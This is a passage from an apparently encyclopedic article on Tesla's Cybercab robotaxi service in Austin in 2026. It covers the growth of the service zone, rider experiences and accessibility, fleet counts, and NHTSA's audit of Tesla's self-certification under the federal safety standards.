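The available evidence suggests that the Cybercab shared a service area with the Model Y in Austin, and no map or measurement of a separate Cybercab zone has turned up. Alvarez called the Austin geofence "the Cybercab's playground", relying on the Tesla commentator Whole Mars Catalog. Guests at the launch event could travel anywhere in Tesla's Austin service area. The app chose between a Cybercab and a Model Y by availability and party size. If the Cybercab had been confined to a smaller area, the app would also have had to consider the destination, which Xinhua doesn't mention. Tesla could still have kept Cybercabs off particular streets without announcing it.

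A few months earlier, the Cybercab would have had a much smaller area to run in. For the first half of 2026, Tesla ran two zones in Austin, one inside the other. Cars with a safety monitor could use all of the larger zone, which Electrek's *Tesla expands unsupervised ‘Robotaxi’ area in Austin* (2026) put at roughly 245 square miles in March. Cars without a monitor were limited to a small part of South Austin, and Electrek estimated from social media sightings that only four to eight were running there.

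Tesla enlarged the inner zone in stages, roughly doubling it each time. At the start of June, it opened the whole Austin service area to unsupervised cars, according to Quartz (2026). If Tesla had launched the Cybercab in April, it would have had to keep the car in that corner of South Austin or give one of the car's two seats to an employee.

### How the zone grew

Tesla publishes the boundary as a map, so the figures in square miles come from outsiders' measurements, which do not always agree. For the first zone, in June 2025, EVwire gave a range of 15 to 20 square miles, while Tesla North's *Tesla Expands Robotaxi Service Area in Austin Ahead of Public Launch* (2025) gave 18. After three enlargements over the next two months, the zone was nearly ten times as large. The third enlargement also removed a phallic outline that had drawn much comment. In October 2025 Tesla added another 44 percent,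 according to Tesla North's *Tesla Expands Austin Robotaxi Geofence by Nearly 50%* (2025), and then did not change the boundary for ten months.

| When | Size of the Austin Robotaxi zone | Places added or covered | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 18 square miles | Part of South Austin | Tesla North |
| Before late August 2025 | 91 square miles | | Particle.news |
| Late August 2025 | 173 square miles | Airport, Tesla's factory | Particle.news |
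| Late October 2025 | 243 square miles | | Tesla North |
| August 31, 2026 | 288 square miles | Neighbourhoods north of the Domain | Teslarati |
| November 2026 | 443 square miles | Manor, Lakeway, southwest to the TX-45 toll road | IT之家 |
| About December 2, 2026 | 689 square miles | Round Rock, edges of Leander and Georgetown | IT之家 |

These measurements are rough. Tesla North put the October 2025 zone at 243 square miles, but Teslarati gave about 264 for the zone before Tesla enlarged it in August 2026. If the boundary did not change in between, the two measurements of the same area differ by 9 percent, as much as the August enlargement. The figure of 288 square miles for the Cybercab's launch could easily be off by 20 square miles in either direction.

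Some accounts put the Austin zone at 690 square miles, which was its size in early December, three months after the Cybercab's launch. Tesla had just added 247 square miles to the earlier 443 (IT之家 gives the total as 689). The figure covers the whole Austin service, and the zone was by then 2.4 times as large as in September.

### Freeways

Tesla's descriptions suggest that the Cybercab can use freeways. According to Alvarez, the support page that appeared on September 3 lists highways, city streets and parking lots as places the car can navigate. Tesla's rider guide, dated September 4, warns that pulling over may take longer on a highway. But these documents describe what Tesla built the car to do, and the company did not promise that a trip in Austin would include a freeway.

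Tesla's driverless cars stayed off highways such as MoPac and US-183, two of the main routes through the city, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour*. A year earlier, Tesla's Model Ys had carried riders on Austin's freeways, but only with a safety monitor in the driver's seat, according to Briefly's *Tesla expands Robotaxi geofence, but not the garage*. Tesla seems to have stopped using the freeways when it removed the monitors from its cars.

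### The 70-minute trip

Lambert's article, published on September 14, retells a rider's post on Reddit's Austin forum. He had booked a Cybercab from 99 Ranch Market, a supermarket, to the Domain. Both are in north Austin, and the drive normally takes about 10 minutes by highway. The Cybercab instead headed south through East Austin, and the ride took 70 minutes. The rider jokingly titled his post "My Cybercab held me hostage for an hour", though riders can end a trip at any time.

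The missing freeways, which Lambert blamed, cannot explain the whole hour, since two places that close together usually have ordinary streets between them. Other riders on the forum said Tesla's cars also seem to avoid level crossings, where a street crosses railway tracks at ground level.

The tracks of the Red Line, a commuter railway, lay between the car and the Domain. Freeways generally cross railways on bridges, so a human driver on the highway would hardly have noticed the tracks. The Cybercab couldn't use the highway, and apparently it couldn't use the crossings on smaller streets either. It followed the railway south to a bridge in East Austin and then had to come back north. The rider found this explanation convincing and wrote that the car had been "basically driving parallel to the Red Line the whole way".

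The zone's boundary may have made matters worse. If the entire route had to stay inside the zone, the car could not use a bridge farther north, outside it.

The rider paid $20, so the app probably priced the detour in advance and the car followed the route set by Tesla's software rather than getting lost. Ten minutes at 40 miles an hour is just under 7 miles, and a 6.5-mile Cybercab trip cost $7.77 on launch day. At the $1.20 to $1.41 a mile that two other trips cost in the first week, $20 pays for 14 to 17 miles. Over 70 minutes, that is an average of 12 to 14 miles an hour, which is slow but believable for a long drive through city streets. He may instead have paid for a short trip at a time of very high demand.

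He had little warning because the app, as Lambert pointed out, estimated the price before booking but not the length of the ride. This is consistent with the rider guide, according to which customers see the fare and the wait for the car before confirming, and the estimated time of arrival on the touchscreen once they are inside.

If the post is accurate, Tesla's software accepted a trip this bad at least once without warning the customer, but one post is not enough to tell how often that happened. A trip that did not need to cross the Red Line might have gone fine on surface streets. The riders deduced the explanation themselves, and Tesla does not seem to have commented.

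There is stronger evidence that the Cybercab avoided freeways than that it avoided level crossings, because Lambert reports avoiding freeways as a general limit on Tesla's driverless cars. Joe Tegtmeyer's Cybercab ride on September 9 averaged about 20 miles an hour, which is consistent with avoiding freeways, although heavy traffic could also explain the low speed.

### Hours, weather and stopping places

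S&P Global's *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors* reported that Tesla's first Model Y taxis did not run overnight or in bad weather. Waymo's cars usually pulled into a parking lot during severe weather, according to EVwire.

Less is known about the Cybercab's first weeks. BASENOR's *Tesla Drops Cybercab Tutorial Video as Austin Rides Go Live* (2026) reported that rides were "going daily" from September 4 at 5 p.m. The time probably refers only to the first day, since Tesla had announced that public rides would open at that hour, but it could also mean that the cars came out at five every afternoon.

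On November 12, Tesla began running its driverless service 24 hours a day in all eight of its Texas and Florida markets. Until then, people in Austin probably could not count on getting a Cybercab in the middle of the night. It is unclear whether storms also took the cars off the road.

Riders could not always choose their pick-up spot. Fortune (2025) reported that Sawyer Merritt complained on the first day of the Model Y service that he was "locked into" the spot the app had chosen. Another invited guest walked about a quarter of a mile before he found his car. Tesla may have fixed this by September 2026, but in the booking steps in the Cybercab's rider guide, riders still enter only a destination.

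Some places inside the boundary may not have been open to riders. The clearest example is from Houston, where Tesla expanded its zone into the shape of a rocket in October. *Tesla’s rocket-shaped Robotaxi map in Houston is partly ‘fake’* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the creator of the monitoring site Robotaxi Tracker found downtown spots in the zone that Tesla would not serve. The app quoted 40 minutes for a two-block trip there. In December, IT之家 reported that enthusiasts had then noticed that the app did not accept bookings everywhere on the Austin map either. The 288 square miles of September are therefore best treated as an upper limit on where a Cybercab would stop.

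### Beyond the September zone

Freeway access matters more as the zone grows. Round Rock, which Tesla added in December, is nearly 20 miles from downtown Austin. At the speed of Tegtmeyer's ride, a Cybercab would take about an hour to get there. There are no known reports through early December that Tesla had opened Austin's freeways to its driverless cars.

Engadget reported that the Cybercab was available only in Austin at launch, and Tesla gave no timetable for other cities. Tesla added Dallas eleven weeks later, on November 19. Kothari writes in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* that riders there order the car through the same app, and that Tesla has concentrated on Texas and Florida because those states impose fewer regulatory obstacles.

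Tesla had been running Model Ys in Dallas since April, in a zone that Electrek (2026) placed around Highland Park. In late October that zone still measured 31 square miles, about a ninth of the area open in Austin when the Cybercab started there, according to IT之家's *造型像火箭！特斯拉休斯顿Robotaxi服务范围扩至10倍，面积是Waymo的5倍* (2026). It had grown to about 150 square miles by early December, but it is unclear how much of that growth came before the first Cybercab rides.

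Houston's zone grew tenfold in October, to 254 square miles, but customers there could still order only Model Ys. People had seen Cybercabs testing and parked in the city. In early December, the public could ride in a Cybercab only in Austin and Dallas. Tesla has announced that Cybercab rides will start in Miami on December 10.

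## How riders got a Cybercab and what the first month was like

In September 2026, riders in Austin requested trips through the Robotaxi app, which sent either a Cybercab or a Model Y. They could not choose between the two. When public rides began, Tesla had at most 45 Cybercabs in the city, and about one in nine of its driverless cars in Texas was a Cybercab. Early reviewers praised the smooth ride but criticised the long waits and the drop-off locations.

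### Booking and the choice of car

To book, a rider opens the app, enters a destination inside the zone on the map, checks the estimated fare and wait, and confirms. The app then notifies the rider that a car is on its way. Tesla's Cybercab rider guide describes these steps in exactly the same words Tesla used in August for the whole Robotaxi service, so the new car did not get its own booking process.

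The app assigned cars based on group size and which cars were available. Groups of three or more got a Model Y. One or two riders could get either a Model Y or a Cybercab, but Engadget reported that they couldn't choose the Cybercab, "at least for now".

On the morning of September 3, Tesla updated the app to show how many people each car seats. In *Tesla Robotaxi App Adds Official Cybercab Support and Seating Display* (2026), BASENOR took this as a sign that riders would choose between the models. Engadget's report suggests otherwise, and Tesla may have added the display only so that groups of three wouldn't expect to fit into a Cybercab. Tesla does not seem to have added a choice of model by early December.

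Riders couldn't choose their car, and Tesla charged more for the same trip in a Model Y. Someone travelling alone might therefore pay the higher fare just because no Cybercab was free, though riders who saw this in the app could wait and try again later.

The riders who compared the two fares at the launch may have seen both prices by changing the number of passengers, since a request for three people would leave only the Model Y available.

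### Getting in

The app shows each rider what colour to look for on the light bar across the front of the car, which helps when several identical gold cars are waiting together. Riders also check the licence plate against the one in the app. For the Robotaxi service in general, Tesla says that a car waits seven minutes at the pick-up point and that the ride may be cancelled after that.

Once the Cybercab has parked, it detects the phone of the person who booked and opens the nearest door, which swings outward and upward. If the car senses something in the way, the door stays shut. Riders can override this by holding down a button on the outside of the car.

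Luggage goes in the trunk, which holds up to 220 pounds. Tesla says it can fit, for example, two suitcases and two carry-on bags. The cabin has no glove box.

The door closes by itself after the rider buckles up. The ride can start once everyone has a seat belt on and the doors and trunk are shut. During the trip, the car may pull over or cancel the ride if it detects someone misusing a belt.

The touchscreen measures 22 inches across, according to Axios. It shows the car's progress and expected arrival time, and riders can use it to adjust the temperature and seats, listen to music or play games. They may have to sign in to their accounts for some media, and Tesla says the car removes their data when the trip ends. In a launch video, Tesla promised that Cybercabs would soon get an internet connection through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network.

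Riders have limited control over the seats, windows and climate system. Each backrest reclines separately, but the two seats move forward and back together, so a tall rider and a short one have to agree on the legroom. The windows open only partway. Riders cannot turn the climate system off completely because the car may need moving air to keep its view clear.

TechSpot's *Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals* describes a video of a hidden joystick on the car's screen that might let a person drive the car. The controls fill one side of the screen and a camera view fills the other. Tesla staff could perhaps use such a joystick to move a stuck car, but Tesla does not offer it to riders, and the rider guide does not mention it.

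### Help, stops and getting out

Riders who need help can touch Support on the screen or phone Tesla. A representative then talks to them through the car's microphone and speakers and may look at them through the cabin camera. An orange symbol on the screen means the microphone is on, and a green one means the camera is on.

One part of Tesla's guide reserves the Stop button on the ceiling for emergencies, but another lists it, along with Pull Over and the app, as a way to end a ride when there is no immediate danger. A rider who just wants to get out early can touch Pull Over instead.

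At the destination, the car parks and flashes its hazard lights. Riders open the door by touching the screen or gently lifting the door lever. Pulling the lever all the way up, as in an emergency or a power failure, can damage the window or trim. If the power is out and the windows are fully closed, the glass may shatter, so Tesla tells riders to turn their heads away before they pull.

After getting out, riders collect anything they left in the trunk and finish the trip in the app, and the doors close. The cabin camera then checks for messes and forgotten items. Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi* lists cleaning fees of $50 for moderate messes, such as spilled food, and $150 for severe ones, including smoking.

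Messes have apparently been a problem. *Musk Says Passengers Do 'Unspeakable Things' In Tesla Cybercabs* (Pappas, 2026) described Tesla as looking for creative ways to keep the cabins clean without a driver to watch the passengers.

### Children and teenagers

Tesla bars children under 13 from the Cybercab. In September 2025, it let only adults ride alone. If that rule still applied, a teenager under 18 could take a Cybercab only with an adult in the other seat, and a parent with two teenagers would need a Model Y.

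The guide has instructions for booster seats, which a small teenager might need. Riders have to secure the boosters with the seat belt because the car lacks the standard metal anchors for child seats.

### Blind riders

Several features of the service should help blind riders. Teslarati reported that Tesla had put braille in the cabin. According to Tesla's website, as quoted by The Autopian, the Robotaxi app works with screen readers, which read phone text aloud, and the cars have space for service animals. The automatic door also means riders don't have to search for a handle.

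Finding the car may be harder. Tesla tells riders to identify it by the colour of its lights and by its licence plate, and a blind person can use neither without help. In Double Tap's *Blind User Reports Accessibility Gaps in Zoox Robotaxi*, Kevin Chao, a blind man who has used driverless cars from Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, called Waymo "by far the best" for accessibility, partly because of its detailed spoken guidance and the sounds that help riders locate the car. He made the comparison before the Cybercab entered service, so his view of Tesla reflects its older cars.

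Starting the ride could be another obstacle for blind riders. In its general instructions from August, Tesla told riders to tap Start Ride in the app, where a screen reader works. In the Cybercab guide, it tells them to use the car's touchscreen instead and does not explain how to do so without sight. A blind rider can still ask for a stop through the app or press the physical Stop button.

### Wheelchair users

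People who use wheelchairs have to move into one of the Cybercab's two seats to ride. EVwire reported that Tesla designed the seating to make this easier. The trunk has room for a small folded wheelchair.

The Cybercab has no driver to fold a wheelchair and lift it into the trunk, so a person travelling alone would have to stow it and then get from the back of the car to the door without it. The car has two seats, so one companion could ride along and help. Anyone whose wheelchair does not fold, which includes many users of powered wheelchairs, probably cannot use the car.

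The Autopian welcomed the large trunk but found Tesla's message about accessibility confusing, and questioned in its headline whether anyone at Tesla knows why people use wheelchairs.

By September 2025, the Robotaxi app was directing Austin riders who needed a wheelchair-accessible vehicle to two other providers, CapMetro Access and Lone Star Medical Transportation, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Robotaxi App Confirms Wheelchair-Accessible Rides Are Coming* (2025). Tesla also stated in the app that it was working on accessible rides of its own. EVwire has since reported on plans for a Tesla robotaxi that wheelchair users could ride in. Until such a car arrives, people who cannot leave their wheelchairs depend on the other providers.

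### How far 45 cars could go

If Tesla had put all 45 Cybercabs into service across Austin's 288 square miles, there would have been one car for every 6.4 square miles. If a typical ride took half an hour, including the drive to the customer, the 45 cars could have given about 90 rides an hour in a city of about a million people.

Axios warned readers that they might have to wait a while for a Cybercab because there were so few of them. The shortage mattered less to riders who were willing to take another car, because the app could send them a Model Y instead.

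Even before the Cybercab arrived, Tesla's customers in Austin and San Francisco had often waited 10 to 16 minutes. When Reuters reporters tried the Model Y service in Dallas and Houston after it opened there, they found long waits and sometimes no cars, according to a report on GDN Online.

### The fleet grows

Tesla registered new Cybercabs quickly after the launch. CNBC reported 449 of them in the Texas records on October 21, ten times as many as seven weeks earlier. By December 4 the number had reached 1,224, according to Tesla Mag, a website that follows the register. The table also shows the number of Waymo cars in Texas on dates with an available count.

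| Date in 2026 | Cybercabs | Tesla Model Ys | All Tesla cars | Waymo cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2 | 45 | 375 | 420 | 988 |
| October 21 | 449 | 362 | 811 | |
| November 10 | | | 1,302 | 1,297 |
| December 4 | 1,224 | 734 | 1,958 | |

All of Tesla's fleet growth up to October 21 came from Cybercabs, while the number of Model Ys fell slightly. Tesla then also doubled its Model Ys while it opened services in Fort Worth and San Antonio. On November 10, it passed Waymo on the Texas register by five cars.

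The split between Tesla's two models is partly inferred. Potter explained in *Jeremy Clarkson Exposes Alarming Flaws During Tesla Cybercab Ride* that independent trackers work it out from patterns in the cars' identification numbers. The method should be reliable because manufacturers encode the model in that number.

### Registered cars and working cars

Not all registered cars carry passengers. Some may be test cars, and others may be charging, under repair or waiting for Tesla to open a new city. Tesla registered 200 Cybercabs on November 17, and they probably did not all start picking up customers at once.

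At the launch, Engadget noted that nobody outside Tesla knew how many of the 45 Cybercabs were working as taxis. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* also called the number in circulation unclear. According to Tesla's manual for emergency crews, the Cybercabs used for Robotaxi rides have the car's name written on them, which gives people on the street a clue.

The best independent count from that week was RobotaxiTracker's, which listed just over 200 unsupervised Teslas across both models in six cities. This suggests that at least half the cars on the Texas register were not in regular service, although the site could have missed some.

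Tesla says its fleet had driven 1 million unsupervised miles by the launch event and about 3.3 million by October 21, an average of 48,000 miles a day in between. Over those weeks, Tesla had an average of roughly 600 cars on the Texas register. If those cars had driven all the miles, each would have averaged about 80 a day.

That distance takes four hours to drive at 20 miles an hour, the average speed of the 19-mile Cybercab ride on September 9. The real average for Texas must have been lower, since cars in Florida drove some of the miles. Either many of the registered cars were parked, or the typical car was idle for most of the day.

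It is therefore hard to tell how much easier it became to get a Cybercab. The number of registered Cybercabs grew 27-fold between September 2 and December 4, but the Austin zone more than doubled in size in that time, and from November 19 Tesla also needed Cybercabs for Dallas. Still, riders in Austin were probably much more likely to get one in December than in September, because Cybercabs' share of Tesla's registered cars in Texas had risen from 11 to 63 percent.

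### The first month's rides

The first public reactions came from guests at the launch event. Tesla investors and social media personalities posted videos of their rides and praised the car's look and feel, according to the Reuters report. Tesla had chosen many of these guests, so their praise is weak evidence of what ordinary customers experienced.

The Verge published a more independent test on September 9. Its reviewer, Mack DeGeurin, spent an hour riding in a Cybercab and called the ride "welcomely smooth", but complained of long waits, awkward drop-off spots and hesitant driving.

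In a headline on October 3, CNBC described a "rocky first month" for the service. Passengers had complained to the network about waits, drop-offs in the wrong place and problems with the doors.

Two of these complaints had come up before with the Model Y service. In Dallas, a Reuters reporter managed to get a ride three times, and each time the car dropped him about a 15-minute walk from his downtown destination, even though the destination was inside the advertised zone. That could make the service useless for someone who cannot walk far. Tesla did not respond when Reuters asked about the problems.

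Model Ys had the same trouble, so the cause is probably Tesla's software for choosing stopping places or the streets Tesla has approved, rather than the Cybercab's design. Tesla could shorten the waits by adding cars. The man whose short trip across north Austin took 70 minutes complained about the route instead.

The doors are more specific to the Cybercab. Passengers open and close a Model Y's doors by hand, but the Cybercab has to recognise a phone, check for obstacles and move the door with a motor, so more can go wrong. A door that fails to close also delays the trip, because riders cannot start until both doors are shut.

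These accounts don't reliably show what a typical ride was like. Fans are more likely to post videos than people who found the trip unremarkable, and dissatisfied passengers are more likely to talk to a reporter. Judging how often rides went wrong would require knowing how many rides Tesla gave, how long people waited and how many rides ended early or in the wrong place.

### Two journalists in November

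Verdicts on the Cybercab still differed widely in two accounts from November. Mike Lowe of the British technology magazine T3 flew to Austin to try the car and wrote *I rode in Cybercab and now think Waymo's days could be numbered* (Lowe, 2026). He wrongly called it the first level 5 vehicle open to the public. A level 5 car could drive anywhere a person can, but the Cybercab works only within Tesla's zones, and Tesla classes it as level 4.

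Jeremy Clarkson, a British broadcaster known for scathing car reviews, had a much worse time. Potter retold his *Sunday Times* column on November 13. The first car Clarkson booked stopped around the corner from his pick-up point and stayed there, while its voice assistant said it was moving. A Tesla representative told him to cancel and order another.

The second car drove normally at first, but Clarkson reported that it then ran red lights and braked hard for obstacles that did not exist. It also struggled when an unattended shopping cart crossed its path. He was seriously worried for about 10 minutes. At his destination, the car kept going and told him it was looking for a safe place to pull over. It passed several spots that he thought were fine.

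The missed pick-up and the search for a stopping place resemble the complaints from September and the trouble Reuters had in Dallas. The claim about the red lights is far more serious, and Potter relied only on Clarkson's word for it. Potter did not mention whether Clarkson had tried the Pull Over or Stop button.

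## Texas authorisation and the federal audit

Tesla could carry paying passengers in the Cybercab because it had declared to both Texas and the federal government that the car was legal. Neither approved the design beforehand. Texas relies on written statements from companies that run driverless cars, including one that the cars meet federal safety standards. NHTSA began an audit of that claim on September 3, the day of the launch event, and no outcome was known as of early December.

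### The state's authorisation

Since 2017, Texas has allowed cars to drive on public roads with nobody inside, and for years companies needed no special permit to carry passengers in them. Governor Greg Abbott signed Senate Bill 2807 on June 20, 2025, two days before Tesla's first Robotaxi rides. The law requires companies to get authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles before carrying passengers or goods commercially in cars without a human driver. The department had to write detailed rules first, so the requirement did not apply until May 28, 2026. By then Tesla had been running its Model Y service for eleven months.

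An applicant must state that its cars can drive themselves at SAE level 4 or 5, obey Texas traffic law and come to a safe stop if the software fails. The cars must also have a data recorder, insurance, a title and a registration, and meet federal safety standards. The applicant must give the state's Department of Public Safety a plan for emergency crews that covers how to reach the company's staff, tell whether a car is driving itself and get it off the road.

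The motor vehicle department checks these papers but does not test how the cars drive. After authorising a company, it can restrict, suspend or revoke the authorisation if it finds that the company's cars endanger the public. Texas sets no limit on the number of cars. Nevada had granted Tesla permission for 10, according to Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*.

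The Cybercab's lack of a steering wheel and pedals matters to the Texas authorisation mainly because Tesla told the state that the vehicle meets federal standards. None of Tesla's statements to Texas specifically addresses these controls, but the one about federal standards would be wrong if NHTSA found that the Cybercab does not meet them.

Ride-hailing companies need a separate licence from the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation. Tesla obtained a one-year licence in August 2025, so it would have had to renew about a month before the Cybercab's launch.

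### What Austin could do

Austin could not refuse the Cybercab, because state law has barred cities from regulating driverless cars since 2017. The city can still enforce traffic law, since Texas treats the owner of the driving software as the car's operator. It can also record incidents, raise problems with the companies and train its emergency crews.

The Austin Fire Department was concerned about how to move a stalled Cybercab, NBC News reported on September 9. Firefighters can steer a Model Y from the driver's seat, but for the Cybercab they learned a procedure that uses the car's touchscreen. The procedure might not work after a crash or an electrical fault, because the screen needs power. It could also delay a crew on its way to a fire.

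Tesla must have a plan for removing its cars from the road, but the city cannot make Cybercabs wait for the fire department to approve that plan before they operate on its streets.

### How carmakers certify their own cars

Under self-certification, federal checks come after a car is on the market. NHTSA said in its September 4 press release that it investigates when a certified vehicle does not appear to comply. In Europe, an authority approves each type of car before the maker can sell it.

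The maker's certificate still has legal force. A company may not issue one if it would have reason to know, using reasonable care, that the certificate is false or misleading. NHTSA quoted this rule to Tesla in September, according to *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026).

Since 2015, federal law has let established carmakers test vehicles that do not meet federal safety standards on public roads, provided they do not sell them afterwards. Tesla could therefore have tested Cybercabs without manual controls in Austin in June even if they did not comply. Once it offered the cars commercially, it depended on its own certification that they met the standards. Tesla confirmed before the launch that it was relying on self-certification, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026).

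### Standards written for a driver

Many of the federal standards were written when every car had a driver, and they require equipment for the driver to use or see. NHTSA later asked Tesla about several of these requirements. *NHTSA Presses Tesla* (Scott, 2026) lists them, and the table adds the standard that contains each one.

| Requirement | Standard | Difficulty for the Cybercab |
|---|---|---|
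| Main brakes that work by a foot control | FMVSS No. 135 | It has no pedals |
| Turn signals that switch off as the steering wheel turns back | FMVSS No. 108 | It has no steering wheel |
| Mirrors and a rear-view camera image | FMVSS No. 111 | It has no side mirrors, and no driver to watch the image |
| A display of the selected gear | FMVSS No. 102 | No one on board selects a gear |
| Warning symbols on the dashboard | FMVSS No. 101 | No driver needs to act on them |
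| A warning light for the stability control system | FMVSS No. 126 | No driver needs to act on it |

Tesla could argue that some of these rules do not apply to a car that no human drives. Federal regulations define the driver as the occupant who sits directly behind the steering controls. The Cybercab has no such occupant, so a rule about what the driver must be able to see would protect nobody. Lambert expected this to be Tesla's main defence.

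NHTSA has accepted parts of this reasoning before. In 2016 it told Google, whose self-driving car project later became Waymo, that it would treat the driving software as the "driver" under some of the standards. In 2022 it rewrote its crash-protection standards to cover cars without manual controls. These precedents help Tesla most with rules about displays and warning lights, because software can receive that information directly.

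They help much less with the brakes. Standard No. 135 reads: "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control." Treating software as the driver does not meet this requirement, because software has no foot, and in 2016 NHTSA told Google that reinterpreting the rule could not solve the problem. Tesla would have to show that none of the requirement applies when a car has no human driver, although the sentence makes no such exception.

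Another possibility is that Tesla certified the car with removable controls. The Cybercabs it tested in the spring had steering wheels and pedals, and NHTSA specifically wrote that the production cars lack "permanently attached" controls. A removable pedal might satisfy the wording of the brake standard during certification. But federal law also forbids manufacturers from disabling required safety equipment, so Tesla would have to explain why it could remove the pedal before carrying passengers. No public evidence shows that Tesla certified the car this way.

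### The exemption Tesla did not request

A carmaker whose design does not meet a standard can ask NHTSA for a temporary exemption, called a Part 555 exemption after the regulation governing it. The company must argue that the vehicle is safe enough without the missing equipment and that an exemption serves the public interest. NHTSA invites public comment and can attach conditions.

An exemption of this kind covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year, and Tesla had not applied for one, according to the trade publication WardsAuto (2026). The limit is 2 percent of the 125,000 Cybercabs a year that Tesla said its factory could build. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) reported that Tesla considers the car compliant and therefore not in need of an exemption, which would restrict production.

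The limit would probably not have constrained the Austin service in its first three months. Tesla had 1,224 Cybercabs on the Texas register on December 4, about half of what an exemption would allow in a year. But it had added almost 1,200 since the start of September, and at that pace it would register 2,500 in about six and a half months. An exemption would have worked for a launch in one or two cities, but not for the national fleet and private sales that Musk had promised.

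### How Zoox came to charge for rides

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also builds a car without a steering wheel or pedals. In 2022 it certified the car itself, as Tesla did with the Cybercab. NHTSA opened an investigation into that certification in March 2023, and Gear Live's *Tesla Said the Cybercab Is Legal. NHTSA Wants to See the Homework* (2026) reports that Zoox later switched to an exemption.

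In August 2025, NHTSA gave Zoox an exemption to demonstrate its cars on public roads and closed the investigation. In return, Zoox had to remove or cover any statement on the cars that they met the federal standards. Zoox began offering the public rides in Las Vegas that September. The rides were free because the exemption allowed demonstrations but not a paid service.

Zoox also petitioned for an exemption that would cover commercial use. NHTSA approved the exemption for a limited deployment in July 2026, as Stan reported, and Zoox began charging for rides in Las Vegas in August, four years after its own certificate. Tesla began regular production of the Cybercab in April 2026 and was charging for rides in September.

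Tesla's route was much faster and avoided a limit on fleet size. However, Zoox has a federal decision that permits its cars to carry paying passengers without the usual controls, while Tesla's right to do so depends on whether its certificate was valid. The Zoox case also shows that NHTSA can settle a certification dispute without ordering a company to scrap its cars. A similar settlement for Tesla would probably include the cap of 2,500 vehicles.

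### File AQ26002

NHTSA opened its Cybercab investigation as an audit query, a request for the data and reasoning behind a company's compliance claims. In the opening document, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency noted that Tesla had certified the cars as meeting every applicable standard and planned to expand to more vehicles and places. NHTSA said it would examine how much the certification relied on Tesla's decisions that some standards were "inapplicable".

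According to the file, public information prompted the audit, and Gear Live pointed out that no crash was involved. NHTSA was checking whether the car had the equipment that federal rules require. Whether the audit cleared Tesla's certificate or found a violation, it would not show whether the software drives safely.

The document gives an estimate of 1,000 vehicles. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Nearly 1,000 Tesla Cybercabs* (2026) used the figure in its headline, but only 45 Cybercabs were on the Texas register at the time. Most of the others must have been test cars, in storage or about to be built. The document also dates "commercial deployment" to September 3, when only invited guests could ride, so it does not show whether anyone paid that evening.

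NHTSA announced the audit on Friday, September 4, the first day the public could book rides. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in the press release that the agency supports automated vehicles but has to make sure companies follow the law. Fortune reported that Tesla's shares fell nearly 6 percent that day, wiping out Thursday's gain. The audit did not stop the service, and Tesla opened bookings as planned.

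### The special order

On September 10, NHTSA followed the audit with a special order, which Tesla was legally obliged to answer. The agency's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, signed the order, which required a responsible Tesla officer to swear that the answers were complete and accurate. Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026) described many of its 21 requests.

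NHTSA asked how many cars Tesla had in service, which cities they ran in, and what speed and road limits Tesla set. Other requests concerned Tesla's possible defences. In Requests 5 to 7, NHTSA asked whether a person could drive the car with temporary controls, whether Tesla had relied on such controls to certify it, and how removing them would be lawful. In Request 10, it asked which standards Tesla considered inapplicable, and why.

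Request 9 was broader. Tesla had to hand over any information indicating that the car failed a standard, even from tests or analyses it thought invalid. A company that certifies its own product could otherwise present only favourable results.

In Request 19, NHTSA quoted the foot-control rule and reminded Tesla that a manufacturer cannot certify that a vehicle without a foot-operated brake complies with it, according to Carscoops. The agency then asked Tesla to explain in detail how the Cybercab complies. It had not formally decided against Tesla, but the car does not seem to meet the rule as the agency had already interpreted it.

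If Tesla failed to answer fully, it risked a lawsuit by the Justice Department and a penalty of up to $27,874 a day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. Lambert emphasised the larger sum, which Tesla would take more than 13 years to reach at one daily penalty. A finding that the cars break the standards would be more serious than a penalty for not answering, because NHTSA could then order a recall, and Tesla could not add a brake pedal with a software update.

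### Tesla's confidential answer

Tesla had until September 30 to reply and asked for eight more weeks. NHTSA extended the deadline by 30 days, to October 30. On October 23, EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026) noted that the agency had announced no finding of a violation.

Tesla answered, but the public version of its reply is one sentence declaring the entire file confidential business information, according to Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*. NHTSA can read the answers, but outsiders still do not know whether Tesla used temporary controls, which standards it set aside or how it dealt with the foot brake.

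Tesla had also asked NHTSA to withhold its answers in June 2025, when the agency asked about the safety of the Model Y service, including how the cars would handle poor weather. Reuters' *Tesla wants US to withhold all answers on robotaxi deployment* (2025) quoted the agency as saying that federal law restricts what it can release once a company has labelled material confidential. The Cybercab file may well contain trade secrets, such as test data or software details, but a legal argument about the meaning of "foot control" seems less likely to be one.

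Rivers wrote his article on November 6, and no later step in the case is known. A week later, Tesla began inviting customers to buy Cybercabs, although the audit was apparently still open. Private sales make a potential recall more serious, because it would affect owners who had paid about $30,000 for a car they could not drive manually.

An October petition about speeding in school zones is separate from the audit. It concerns Tesla's Robotaxis in general, not the Cybercab's missing controls.

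### The proposal to change the brake rule

In June 2026 the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent body, had already proposed relaxing the requirement that causes Tesla the most trouble. Under the proposal, Standard No. 135 would no longer require hand- and foot-operated brake controls in vehicles that only software will ever drive. The Next Web's *Trump DOT proposes dropping the brake pedal requirement for fully autonomous vehicles* named Tesla and Zoox as the companies that stood to gain.

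The cars would still have to stop within the same distances. Today's tests involve pressing a pedal, so manufacturers would use other tests to show that the car can brake on command, EVwire reported. NHTSA was separately developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave in traffic, and it would keep its power to order recalls of unsafe systems.

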